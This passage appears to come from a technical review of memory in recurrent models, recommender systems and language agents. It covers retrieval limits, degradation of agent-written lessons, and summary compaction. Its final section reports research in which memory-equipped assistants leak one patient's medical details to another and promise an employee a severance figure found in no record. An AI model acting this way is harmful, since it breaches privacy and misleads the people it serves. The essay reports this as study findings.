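To give each snapshot its own key, the model inserts a special marker into the text, uses it to read the snapshot, and computes the key from the result. For each later token, the model compares the token's query with these keys, reads a weighted average of the snapshots, and adds it to what it reads from the current state. It can also put weight on an empty option when the past isn't useful. Without this option, the average score for finding hidden items fell from 51% to 46%.

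On six sets of questions about documents, the snapshots raised Gated DeltaNet's average from 19.2% to 23.3%. Two transformers scored 31.3% and 33.2%, so the snapshots closed only about a third of the gap. But on texts of 32,000 tokens, twice the length used in training, the transformers failed all six tests of finding hidden items, while MARCH still found some in each. The transformers probably failed because of how they represent position, since they had handled shorter texts well.

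More frequent snapshots generally helped with long texts. At 16,000 tokens, models trained with a snapshot every 2,048 tokens found 28% of the hidden items, and those with one every 256 tokens found 45%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed interval wastes snapshots when little changes and can miss details when a lot changes at once. An observer might do better by saving its state whenever an actor does something surprising. Snapshots also don't increase the capacity of the state itself, so each one still contains interference from everything before it.

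### Mixing recurrence with attention

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models, for example, use Mamba and attention. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why the combination can work better than either type of layer alone.

In some tasks, a small piece of information from far back determines which of many nearby details is needed. For instance, a number earlier in the text might specify how many tokens to look back for the answer. A purely recurrent model needs a state that grows with the number of details it might have to return. A transformer that sees only a limited window of recent tokens at each layer needs windows that together reach back to the number. In a hybrid, the recurrent layers can carry the number forward while attention finds the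 detail, so neither the recurrent state nor the attention window has to be large.

Cooper and colleagues built small hybrids that solve two tasks of this kind, and also trained hybrids from scratch. On some tasks, these matched or beat recurrent models and transformers with six times as many weights. They also did better on sequences longer than those in training.

This division of labour suits an observer that must remember one stable fact, such as an actor's favourite colour, and combine it with details of the room in view. It suits rare events less well, because their details lie far in the past. If an actor turned back only once, a thousand steps ago, a hybrid whose attention covers the last hundred steps can use that event only if its recurrent layers have kept it.

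## Do user profiles and written summaries lose rare details too?

Both user profiles and written summaries can lose rare details, but the evidence is stronger for summaries. Online shops and video apps face ToMnet's problem on a much larger scale, because they have to predict the next click of hundreds of millions of people, many with thousands of past events. Language agents face it when the record of their work becomes too long for them to read in practice.

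### One vector per shopper

Around 2017, a typical neural network for predicting clicks on advertisements turned each product a person had viewed into an embedding, then added up or averaged the embeddings. The resulting vector was the same whichever advertisement the network was scoring. In *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2017) called this fixed-length vector a bottleneck for people with varied interests. They worked at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, whose system had to score hundreds of advertisements per visitor in under 10 milliseconds. A much longer vector would have slowed the system down and made overfitting worse.

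Their network, DIN, computes a different vector for each advertisement A:

v(A) = Σⱼ a(eⱼ, v_A) · eⱼ

Here eⱼ is the embedding of the j-th past behaviour, v_A is the embedding of the advertisement, and a is a small network that scores how relevant they are to each other. If a swimmer sees an advertisement for goggles, the bathing suit she once bought should count for more than the shoes she bought last week. The advertisement acts as the query, and each past behaviour is both key and value.

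Unlike ToMMY, DIN doesn't make the weights add up to one. If 90% of a person's history is clothes and 10% is electronics, a T-shirt matches far more of the history than a phone does, so its weights have a larger sum. A softmax would remove this difference, even though how often someone bought clothes helps predict whether they will buy them again.

AUC, the usual score for such models, is the probability that the model ranks an item the person clicked above one they did not, so random guessing scores 0.5. Attention raised AUC from 0.862 to 0.882 on Amazon electronics reviews, from 0.730 to 0.734 on film ratings, and from 0.597 to 0.603 on Alibaba's own advertisements. Two improvements to the training method raised the Alibaba score further, to 0.608. In a live test in May and June 2017, the complete system raised the click rate by up to 10.0% and revenue per thousand views by up to 3.8%.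 Attention explains only part of these live gains, since it accounts for about half of the offline gain on Alibaba's data.

Another of their experiments suggests that rare products carry useful information. Alibaba's data contained 600 million products. A model that kept only the 20 million most frequent scored 0.598, while one that kept them all and used a training method designed to prevent overfitting scored 0.603.

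### Searching 54,000 clicks

DIN compared every past behaviour with every advertisement, which was practical only for short histories, usually fewer than 150 behaviours. Alibaba's later model, MIMN, updates a fixed-size matrix after each new behaviour and can handle histories of about 1,000 behaviours. *Search-based User Interest Modeling with Lifelong Sequential Behavior Data* (Qi, Zhu et al., 2020) reports that MIMN became imprecise when histories reached 10,000 behaviours or more, because the matrix accumulated noise.

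Their Search-based Interest Model, SIM, keeps the records and searches them in two stages. The first stage selects behaviours in the same product category as the advertisement, using a 22-terabyte index with two levels of keys, the user and the category. The second stage applies attention to the few hundred selected behaviours and takes into account how long ago each one happened.

On a public dataset from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, with up to 500 behaviours per person, a model given only the latest 100 scored 0.921. Adding a plain average of the older ones raised this to 0.928, and MIMN also scored 0.928. A version of SIM that selects behaviours by comparing embeddings instead of categories scored 0.942, or 0.950 when it was also given the time of each behaviour. The histories were short enough for MIMN to process in full, so SIM's advantage didn't come from having access to more of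 the history.

In a live test in January and February 2020, SIM raised the click rate by 7.1% and revenue per thousand views by 4.4% compared with MIMN. SIM could use histories of up to 54,000 behaviours, so the longer history may explain part of the gain here. Qi and colleagues compared SIM's clicks with those of an older model that used only the last 14 days of behaviour. SIM drew a larger share of clicks on products from categories the person had last looked at more than two weeks earlier.

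That evidence concerns old interests, which may not be rare. For example, someone may have bought camping gear many times last summer. Searching by category can also miss a single informative event. If the shop lists bathing suits under clothing and goggles under sports equipment, a category search for goggles won't pass the swimmer's bathing suit to the second stage.

### The fixed-size summary returns

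By 2026, video apps had histories so long that even searching them was expensive. A user of Douyin, a Chinese short-video app, can easily produce 100,000 events in a year. Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SequenceO1*, describe a system, now serving all of Douyin's traffic, that applies attention to the latest 10,000 events and compresses the whole history into a fixed-size "sketch" of typically 512 to 1,024 vectors. In its basic form, each vector in the sketch is

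sⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ · xᵢ, where Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ = 1 for every event i

Here xᵢ is the embedding of event i and Aⱼᵢ is the share of it that goes into vector j. Ordinary attention divides a fixed total weight among the events, and some get almost none. In the sketch, each event's weights across the vectors add up to one, so no event drops out entirely. But with 100,000 events and 1,024 vectors, each vector sums about 98 events' worth of weight on average. An unusual event stays distinct only if it goes into a vector that few other events share.

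The sketch doesn't depend on which video the system is scoring, so the system can compute it once and reuse it. Guan and colleagues measured how well models predict whether a viewer will finish a video. Compared with attention over 512 events, attention over up to 100,000 improved the score by 1.29%, and the system with the sketch improved it by 1.07%. The system with the sketch therefore kept 83% of the gain, while reuse and compression cut the training computation for this part of the model about 50-fold. The missing 17% is an average over all predictions and could be concentrated in a few unusual ones.

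Other companies have made different choices. *ECHO* (2026) describes a system at the rival app Kuaishou that still retrieves past events relevant to each video. In a seven-day live test, it increased the time people spent in the main app by 0.24% compared with a system that already combined retrieval with compression. *ChronicleRec* (2026) returns to a small fixed set of vectors per user, arguing that retrieval gives too much weight to behaviours that superficially resemble the target. *KuaFu* (2026) reports a 1.37% rise in sales from compressed profiles that cover two years of behaviour instead of one. The new profiles were also refreshed weekly instead of monthly, so the longer history may not explain the whole rise.

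### A user vector against retrieved records

Language models that adapt to individual users allow a more direct comparison. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAP-PER, which gives a language model two kinds of information about the user. One is a short set of vectors learned for that user, which stays the same for every question. The other is an attention-weighted average of the user's past records, recomputed for each question. Cao and colleagues tested the system with each part removed.

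| Task | Neither | Records only | User vectors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 64.2% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| Categorising news (accuracy) | 78.9% | 80.8% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 59.5% | 65.7% | 73.3% | 75.1% |
| Predicting product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.286 | 0.188 | 0.241 | 0.170 |
| Writing headlines (word overlap) | 0.202 | 0.212 | 0.218 | 0.219 |
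| Writing paper titles (word overlap) | 0.512 | 0.507 | 0.523 | 0.538 |

The user vectors alone did better than the records alone on four tasks, equally well on one, and worse on product ratings. Using both gave the best results on every task, but the records added almost nothing for news and headlines. These tasks mostly depend on a person's usual tastes and style, which a short summary can hold. None of them tests recall of something the person did only once.

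Pasting retrieved records into the model's input as text worked less well. On film tags, this method scored 58.6% to 59.8%, and a written profile scored 59.2%. The comparison favours TAP-PER, though, because Cao and colleagues trained the language model to use TAP-PER's vectors.

TAP-PER also gives older records less weight. Before the softmax, it subtracts λ · log(1 + Δt) from each record's score, where Δt is the record's age and λ is learned. This multiplies the record's weight by (1 + Δt)^(−λ). At λ = 1, a record that is 99 time units old gets a hundredth of the weight of an equally good match from the present. ToMMY's formula has no such age penalty.

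A model that has trouble reading long texts can do better with a fixed-size memory than with the complete history. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) stores each user's history in a fixed number of learned slots. With 128,000 tokens of history, language models of up to 8 billion parameters did better with the slots than with the full text.

### Lessons that agents rewrite

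A user profile can also be written in ordinary sentences. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes one method, LLM-TRSR, in which a language model reads a person's history in blocks and revises a written profile after each one. This makes the method a recurrent model whose state is the written profile. Many language agents similarly turn their completed tasks into written lessons and revise those lessons as they go.

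Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested how repeated revision affects such lessons. Their main test uses puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and write a program that applies it. They chose 19 puzzles that the language model GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model then went through the same puzzles with the correct solutions and updated its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved 10 of the 19 with the lessons in its input. When it wrote the lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it solved 18.

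Over ten repeats of the experiment, the model still did better with a single pass than with step-by-step updates, but by a smaller margin, averaging 70.0% against 55.8%. The original 100% was probably partly luck, since puzzles chosen because a model has just solved them tend to look harder on a second attempt. A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a better estimate of how much the lessons hurt performance. Without memory, the model solved an average of 58.5% of them per attempt. With lessons, it solved 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten. Over ten attempts without memory, it solved every puzzle at least once, but with the lessons from the tenth round, it never solved 13 of them.

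The same experience helped GPT-5.4 much more in its original form than as lessons. On 50 new puzzles of the same types, the model solved 38.6% without memory, 76.6% with the earlier solutions in its input, and 43.2% with lessons updated after each of 400 puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The smaller model GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of the tasks without memory, 91% with a record of each past episode, and between 57% and 75% with three published methods for writing lessons. The episode records were also shortened, but each one separately, so the lower scores evidently came from combining episodes rather than from shortening in general. Lessons scored higher in a few cases. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, one model scored 76% with lessons written with the help of correct answers and 73% with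 all the episode records.

### What goes wrong in an update

An update can lose information in three ways. The model may leave something out when it first summarises an episode, misinterpret the episode because of its existing lessons, or damage old lessons by editing them. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by restricting what the model could see and do after each puzzle.

| What the model could do | Puzzles solved after 400 updates |
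|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Their results suggest that editing is not the most damaging single step, although they call it that. Forbidding edits gained only 6.8 points, about as much as the default result varied between runs, while hiding the old lessons gained another 20. Hiding them no longer helped when the model processed eight puzzles at a time, so old lessons seem to do most harm when updates are frequent. Larger batches generally helped. Updating after every 32 puzzles instead of every one raised the final score from 43.2% to 59.0%.

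The lessons had merged different types of puzzle, extended rules to cases where they didn't apply, and lost exceptions and conditions. For example, lessons about moving household objects misled agents on tasks that required cleaning the object first. In an online shopping test, one faulty lesson led the agent to keep clicking through to the next page instead of buying the product. An exception matters in few cases, so a summary written to be generally useful can easily omit it.

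Zhang and colleagues also let newer models manage their own memory, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete it.

| Model | Without memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Every model declined from its best score, but picking the best of several checkpoints exaggerates the decline, and each score covers only 50 puzzles. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle higher than its score without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 still finished four puzzles above its own score without memory. The results show that stronger models can have this problem too, but not that written lessons always end up useless. The tests don't cover GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released.

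Padding the input to about 790,000 tokens with irrelevant puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points, so long inputs don't explain the decline. An automatic search for better instructions recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the instructions it found were to treat the lessons only as tentative hints.

### Reversible and irreversible compaction

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) places written summaries in the same framework as recurrent states and shortened KV caches. The framework comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how much accuracy a compressed copy must lose. Here, the "rate" is the size of the memory, and the "distortion" is the harm to later answers. The goal of every method is to minimise distortion without exceeding a size limit, B.

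They call compaction reversible if the system can recover what it removed when that information is needed to answer a later question. An agent compacts its working memory reversibly when it moves old conversations into a searchable archive, but not when it overwrites them with a summary.

This distinction matters most when a summary is rewritten many times. Suppose each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a particular fact. The fact then has only an 8% chance of surviving 50 rewrites, so it fades like an input to a simple recurrent network. A habit is more likely to survive because it recurs in new episodes and can be added to the summary again.

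Colaco and Lahjouji tested this with a small language model of 1.5 billion weights, which compacted its working memory as it read a long document containing twelve facts. When it replaced the memory with a summary, it later recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and it did worst when it summarised most often. When it kept the original passages in an archive and retrieved the relevant one, it recalled about 95% of the facts, however often it compacted.

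They had predicted that errors from repeated summarizing would grow faster than the number of summaries. The results don't clearly show this, since even infrequent summaries lost roughly half the facts. The two methods also used different amounts of storage, because the archive kept the entire document. The experiment is still the most direct evidence here about details mentioned only once, and it shows a large loss.

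The mathematical part of their account is less convincing. For a question Q with answer Y, they give the bound

error ≥ ( H(Y | Q) − B − 1 ) / log₂|Y|

where H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits and |Y| is the number of possible answers. A yes/no answer has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the right-hand side is never above zero and the bound says nothing. They also put the cost of not knowing the question in advance at H(Q), the uncertainty about which question will come. For 500 equally likely questions about independent yes/no facts, that is about 9 bits, whereas the bound on random access codes puts the cost of error-free answers at 499 bits. That bound gives a much better idea of what a summary has to give up.

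### Notes on poker opponents

The written notes closest to a character embedding come from a poker experiment. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of the language model Claude Sonnet played 100 hands against one another in each session. In half of the 20 sessions, the players could write notes between hands and read them later. The experiment also varied whether the players received advice on poker strategy, with five sessions for each of the four combinations.

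Players with notes soon described their opponents in general terms, such as "tight-passive", and then began to predict what those opponents would do in particular situations. One noted that an opponent called Doyle folded to aggressive bets late in a hand, then used a weak hand to bluff him into folding. Players with notes and strategy advice made bluffs based on predictions about an opponent in 18.2% of hands, and players with notes but no advice did so in 11.6%. Lin and Hou found no such bluffs in the sessions without notes.

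It is much less clear that the notes were accurate. Lin and Hou checked 56 descriptions against the opponents' actual play, and 31 (55.4%) were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the rest of the table. That rate is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. More emphatic descriptions did tend to concern players who differed more from the others (correlation 0.36). Players also changed their behaviour more after writing a description than players without notes did at arbitrary points, but one of the statistical tests found no significant effect.

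All the players were copies of the same model, so there may have been few lasting differences to discover. Claude Sonnet also rated how sophisticated the players' reasoning about opponents was, and another language model, GPT-4o, checked a sample of the ratings. Lin and Hou didn't let the players without notes write any, which made it harder for those players to show such reasoning. The study supports the claim that notes let an agent build an understanding of an opponent over many hands. It didn't test whether the notes preserved rare events, and a label like "tight-passive" would not preserve them.

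Written notes have an advantage over vectors because a person can read them and find the mistakes. But an uncorrected mistake can influence every later decision that relies on the note.

### What summaries save

Summaries remain attractive because they let agents do long tasks with much less computation. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights to summarise other agents' histories. During training, they hid about half of a history and used a second model to reconstruct it from the summary and the visible remainder. The summariser received a higher reward when the reconstruction was accurate and the summary was short. Like the reconstruction task that helped HCAM's agents, this training doesn't depend on how the memory will later be used.

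| Test | Full history | SumOne's summaries | Only the recent history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, score | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Web research, cost per question | $0.170 | $0.038 | $0.047 |
| Software repair, share solved | 63% | 59% | 46% |
| Software repair, cost per task | $0.286 | $0.071 | $0.097 |

The summaries cut costs by about three quarters with a small loss in performance, and they worked far better than deleting the older history. The same summariser worked with five language models and four kinds of agent software without further training. However, the agents summarised their history only about 1.6 times per research question and 2.5 times per software task, so errors had little chance to build up.

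The loss was much larger when the questions were about the history itself. On LongMemEval-S, a test of memory for long series of conversations, a model answered 77% of the questions correctly with the full history and 47% with SumOne's summaries. On questions about a detail from a single conversation, the figures were 81% and 48%. A summary can evidently keep what an agent needs to finish its current task and still omit much of what someone may ask about later.

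In the puzzle experiments, the original solutions helped far more on new puzzles of the same types than lessons written by current models did. These results don't support another argument for summaries, that general lessons should carry over to new situations better than records of particular episodes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues still think some form of abstraction is necessary in the long run, because raw histories grow without limit and are hard to combine into new solutions.

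As a history grows, the main difficulty is reading it, since storing text takes few resources. In the software tests, agents that kept their full history processed 4.1 million input tokens per task, compared with 1.09 million for those with summaries. An agent with an archive avoids much of this reading because it reads only the records it retrieves, but as the archive grows, each search has to find the right record among a larger number of similar ones.

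## When does retrieval miss the event it is looking for?

A stored event helps an observer only if a search finds it, and a search can fail even when the record itself is intact. A crowd of weak matches can outweigh the right record, its key may not resemble the question, and some questions depend on many records at once. (Keys can also go out of date while the encoder is still learning.)

### A crowd of weak matches

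Suppose a ToMMY-style memory holds 500 records. One of them matches the query perfectly, with a cosine of 1, and each of the other 499 has a cosine of 0.5. The weight of the perfect match is

w = 1 / ( 1 + 499 · exp(−0.5/β) )

At a temperature of β = 1, the event's record gets only 0.3% of the weight, so the search returns almost nothing of the event. The weight is 23% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05. It shrinks as the memory grows, unless the search uses only the few best-matching records.

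| Records | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1, ten best records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3% | 75% | 99.8% | 94% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| 25,000 | 0.007% | 0.6% | 47% | 94% |

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the highest and lowest scores in a softmax differ by at most δ, each of n records gets a weight between (1/n) · exp(−δ/β) and (1/n) · exp(δ/β), where β is the temperature. If δ and β stay fixed as the memory grows, even the best match's weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n. ToMMY's scores are cosines, so its δ can't exceed 2.

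Transformers have no such built-in limit, but Veličković and colleagues show that a finite vocabulary also keeps their scores within a fixed range. In a test of the language model Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code, δ averaged 5.7 across the model's attention heads (the parts that each run a separate search). A head with that value can put at most about 7% of its weight on one token. The highest value was 14.8, which allows a head to put nearly all its weight on one token.

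They also trained a small attention network on sets of up to 16 items to find the largest item and report one of its features. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

A lower temperature is the obvious remedy, and it doesn't have to fall very far. In the example above, the perfect match keeps half of the weight if β is about 0.5 / ln n, which is 0.08 for 500 records and 0.036 for a million. But lowering the temperature helps only if the right record has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues lowered it automatically whenever the weights were spread out, and accuracy rose only from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. In large sets, a wrong item often scored highest, and a lower temperature gives that item even more weight.

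Sharp searches are also harder to train. At β = 0.05, a record that scores 0.5 below the top record gets about 1/22,000 of the top record's weight and a similarly tiny share of the error signal. If the search ranks the right record low at the start of training, there is almost no signal to correct the mistake. With top-k selection, records outside the best k get no signal. Veličković and colleagues note that training large transformers to put all their attention weight on a single item tends to work badly. Ordinary attention can become sharper only if the network's weights grow, which encourages overfitting.

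A designer can instead train with a soft search and sharpen it later, or give the search its own training signal, as Kaiser and colleagues did. ToMMY's re-focusing stage can't replace either method, because it can't recover an event that all ten of its searches have lost through averaging.

### The key describes how the event looked

Retrieval can miss a useful record when the record's key doesn't resemble the query. Suppose an actor walks down a corridor and glances into a side room with a ladder in it. Ten episodes later, the ball it wants is on a high shelf. Recalling the glance would help the observer predict that the actor will fetch the ladder. But the query describes a ball out of reach, while the record's key mostly describes a walk down a corridor, because nothing about the glance seemed important when the observer stored it.

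In *CAST*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Caroline tells Melanie that Gina's team won first place the night before. Melanie asks what they performed, and Caroline answers that it was a contemporary piece called "Finding Freedom". Someone later asks for the name of the piece Gina performed when her team won. The message with the answer mentions neither Gina nor the win, so a similarity search often returns later small talk about Gina's love of dance instead.

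CAST, a memory system for language agents, stores each message with the messages just before and after it. It groups these short windows into scenes when they match on at least two of time, place and topic. Each scene goes into the file of every person it mentions, so the conversation about "Finding Freedom" is in Gina's file even though she never speaks in it.

On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, a language model judge accepted 81% of CAST's answers to open-domain questions, compared with 57% for ordinary vector search. Leaving out the neighbouring messages lowered CAST's score by 13 points. On questions about a single fact, though, CAST scored 54.6%, hardly better than the 54.3% of HippoRAG, an earlier memory system that links facts in a graph. CAST uses its scenes only to reorder passages that a HippoRAG-style search has already found, so the scenes can't recover a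 passage that the search missed.

The encoder also trains on few examples of rare events, so it may not learn to write good keys for them. One precaution is to give each record several keys, such as the place, the objects in view and the actor's movement, so that a query needs to match only one of them. In the corridor example, the key for objects in view would include the ladder.

### Can a search return any set of records?

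Large archives often use embedding search, which turns each record and each query into a single vector and returns the k records that score highest. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that the number of dimensions limits which sets of records such a search can return. Suppose every possible set of k records, out of n, has to be the answer to some query, and each record in the set has to score at least 2γ higher than every record outside it. If all vectors have length one, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

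d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k records.

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. If two queries retrieve different sets, one ranks some record i above some record j, and the other ranks j above i. Because of the margin, the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap. These balls all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

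At γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, eight dimensions allow at most 11⁸, or about 214 million, sets of records. That could cover every pair from about 20,700 records, but every set of ten from only 35 records. By this bound, finding any single record among 25,000 requires only five dimensions. The limit hardly affects an observer that needs one event, but it matters for one that needs arbitrary groups of events. For sets of 1,000 from a million records, the bound is 3,296 dimensions, not far below the 4,096 of the largest embeddings in research.

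To test real search models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people and the things they like, with 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?". Each question has two correct profiles, drawn from the same set of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair in that set. The best embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct profiles in their first 100 results. In a smaller version with only those 46 profiles, none of the models found every correct profile, even with 20 results per question.

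However, the number of dimensions can't be the main reason for these failures. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version, while the real models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Later theory also makes the limit look less severe. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, by Wang, Yin and colleagues, shows that without a required margin, the number of dimensions has to grow with k, the number of records retrieved, but not with n, the total number of records. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, by Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), proves that the best possible margin takes k · log(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor, which grows slowly as an archive expands.

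Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, found that retrieval fails mostly because new questions are turned into the wrong queries. For each question in 20 datasets, they left the stored vectors unchanged and computed a query vector to retrieve the correct documents. On nearly all the datasets, these query vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the correct documents, while the networks that produce queries from text rarely retrieved more than 50%.

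Fine-tuning helped these networks with the training questions but not with new ones. On LIMIT, a model with 4 billion weights learned the training questions perfectly, then found only 6.8% of the correct profiles for new questions, although it had seen all of those profiles in training. Wikum and colleagues caution that part of the gap may reflect how they fine-tuned.

They also constructed a task in which a small network could produce perfect queries, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to learn them. This shows that a good query can be hard to learn even when a small network could produce it. The task is artificial, though, and a method that examines individual examples can solve it quickly.

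Several other kinds of search do better on LIMIT:

- **Several vectors per record.** A multi-vector model keeps a vector for each token. It finds the best match in the record for each token of the query and adds up the scores. In Wikum and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned model of this kind found 99.8% of the correct profiles for new questions. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that on some tasks single vectors must be exponentially large while multi-vector embeddings can stay fairly small.
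- **Matching words.** BM25, an older method that looks for shared words, came close to a perfect score. But its score fell by about 90% on the small version when Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the profiles with synonyms.
- **Reading the candidates.** The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it had the 46 profiles in its input. With a long history, a cheap search first has to choose which records the model reads, and the model can't recover a record that this search missed.

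*With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrieval models have blind spots for particular entities and that simple probes can predict them. A memory system might be able to use such probes to find the records it is likely to miss and give them extra keys.

### Counts, order and things that never happened

Suppose an actor took the red ball in ten episodes. If those ten records match the query equally well and no others come close, each gets a tenth of the weight. The average is the same as if the actor had taken the red ball once, so the count is lost. (Alibaba's DIN avoided this by not making its weights add up to one.)

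Retrieval can also miss the order of events. ToMMY processes each past episode separately and doesn't record which came first. If an actor switched from red balls to blue ones, the memory contains both habits but not the change. The search also returns a result even when no record is relevant, because the softmax weights always add up to one.

Retrieving the records separately and counting them works only if the search finds them all. If it finds each of ten events with an independent probability of 90%, it finds all ten only 35% of the time, and every miss makes the count too low.

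*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests language agents on questions of this kind. An agent plays a text adventure or a visual survival game, then answers about 80 questions about what happened. A program computes the correct answers from the game's log. The table shows the percentage of text-game questions that GPT-5.1 answered correctly, either with the whole game record in its input or with one of three memory systems. The last column shows the scores of people who could consult the record of their own game.

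| Question | Whole record | Mem0 | LangMem | A-MEM | People with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact | 76.7 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 51.4 | 80.6 |
| A fact found through another fact | 35.7 | 8.7 | 33.0 | 34.6 | 59.4 |
| A pattern over many steps | 30.7 | 23.0 | 34.2 | 21.0 | 53.9 |
| Which event came first | 54.1 | 53.5 | 70.1 | 62.7 | 76.0 |
| An event that never happened | 46.9 | 92.1 | 87.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
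| All questions, including two other types | 49.7 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 65.6 |

Questions about patterns, such as the longest run of identical moves, were among the hardest. Li and colleagues inspected the errors and found that agents systematically undercounted on questions about counts and sets because they left out some events. Agents also sometimes missed the one step a question depended on and then declared the question unanswerable. This probably explains part of Mem0's high score on questions about events that never happened, since a system that often fails to find events will tend to answer those questions correctly.

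Scores also fell as the games got longer. Mem0 averaged 44% in games of fewer than 200 steps and 29% in games that reached the 200-step limit. LangMem's average fell from 57% to 47%, and A-MEM's from 53% to 48%. The highest overall score in text games was 51.9%, for A-MEM with the smaller model Qwen3-32B. In the visual game it was 43.8%, for GPT-5.1 without a memory system. Each agent played its own games, so the systems did not answer identical questions. The models tested are also older than the best ones of late 2026.

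Memory systems can look better when tested on fixed conversations. Li and colleagues compared their results with those from LoCoMo and LongMemEval, whose questions are about conversations written by someone else. A-MEM was also the strongest memory system on LongMemEval. On LoCoMo, memory systems improved answers about time by 17 to 35 points, but in the text games they lowered Qwen3-32B's score on such questions by 7 to 14 points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to compressed memories that blur the order of individual steps. With GPT-5.1, however, LangMem raised the same score by 16 points, so the harm depends on the model as well as the memory system.

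Some of these problems have simple remedies. If records carry the time of each event, a program can sort them and detect a change. It can also count events exactly by reading the whole log instead of searching for the best matches, if each record labels its event clearly. To recognize that an event is absent, the search needs either an empty option that can take most of the weight, like the one MARCH uses for its snapshots, or a minimum score below which it returns nothing.

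### The price of a growing archive

Suppose an observer writes one record per second, with 64 numbers in the key and 64 in the value. At 32 bits per number, a year's records take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. But matching ten queries against every key takes about 315 million comparisons per prediction.

Approximate indexes and two-stage searches like HCAM's greatly reduce this work but can skip the right record. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists efficiency and trustworthiness among six open challenges for agent memory.

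### Finding a record that should stay private

Retrieval can also return notes that match the question well but belong to the wrong person. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe an office assistant at a medical practice that has stored notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes and puts details from them in its reply, even though nobody has attacked the system.

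Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied whether such mistakes become more common as ordinary, harmless records accumulate. They froze copies of each memory at different ages and gave every copy the same 40 requests. Counting mistakes over time would not have answered the question, because on emails from the energy company Enron, violations rose even for an assistant without memory as the company approached collapse and the emails became more sensitive. They attributed a mistake to the memory only if the reply was unsafe, the same model replied safely without memory, and the unsafe content could have come from the retrieved records.

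Researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two simulated offices, each with about 4,000 interactions. The rate of unsafe replies generally rose as the memory filled. In the simulated offices, it reached roughly 30% to 50% for designs that search widely through old records, while it often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that kept mainly recent ones. These rates come from requests chosen because they had caused problems in a pilot run, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen in normal use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The trend also held when the researchers shuffled the interactions, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

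Summaries also created a risk that the assistant would give a figure found in none of the original records. In one example, a memory had combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

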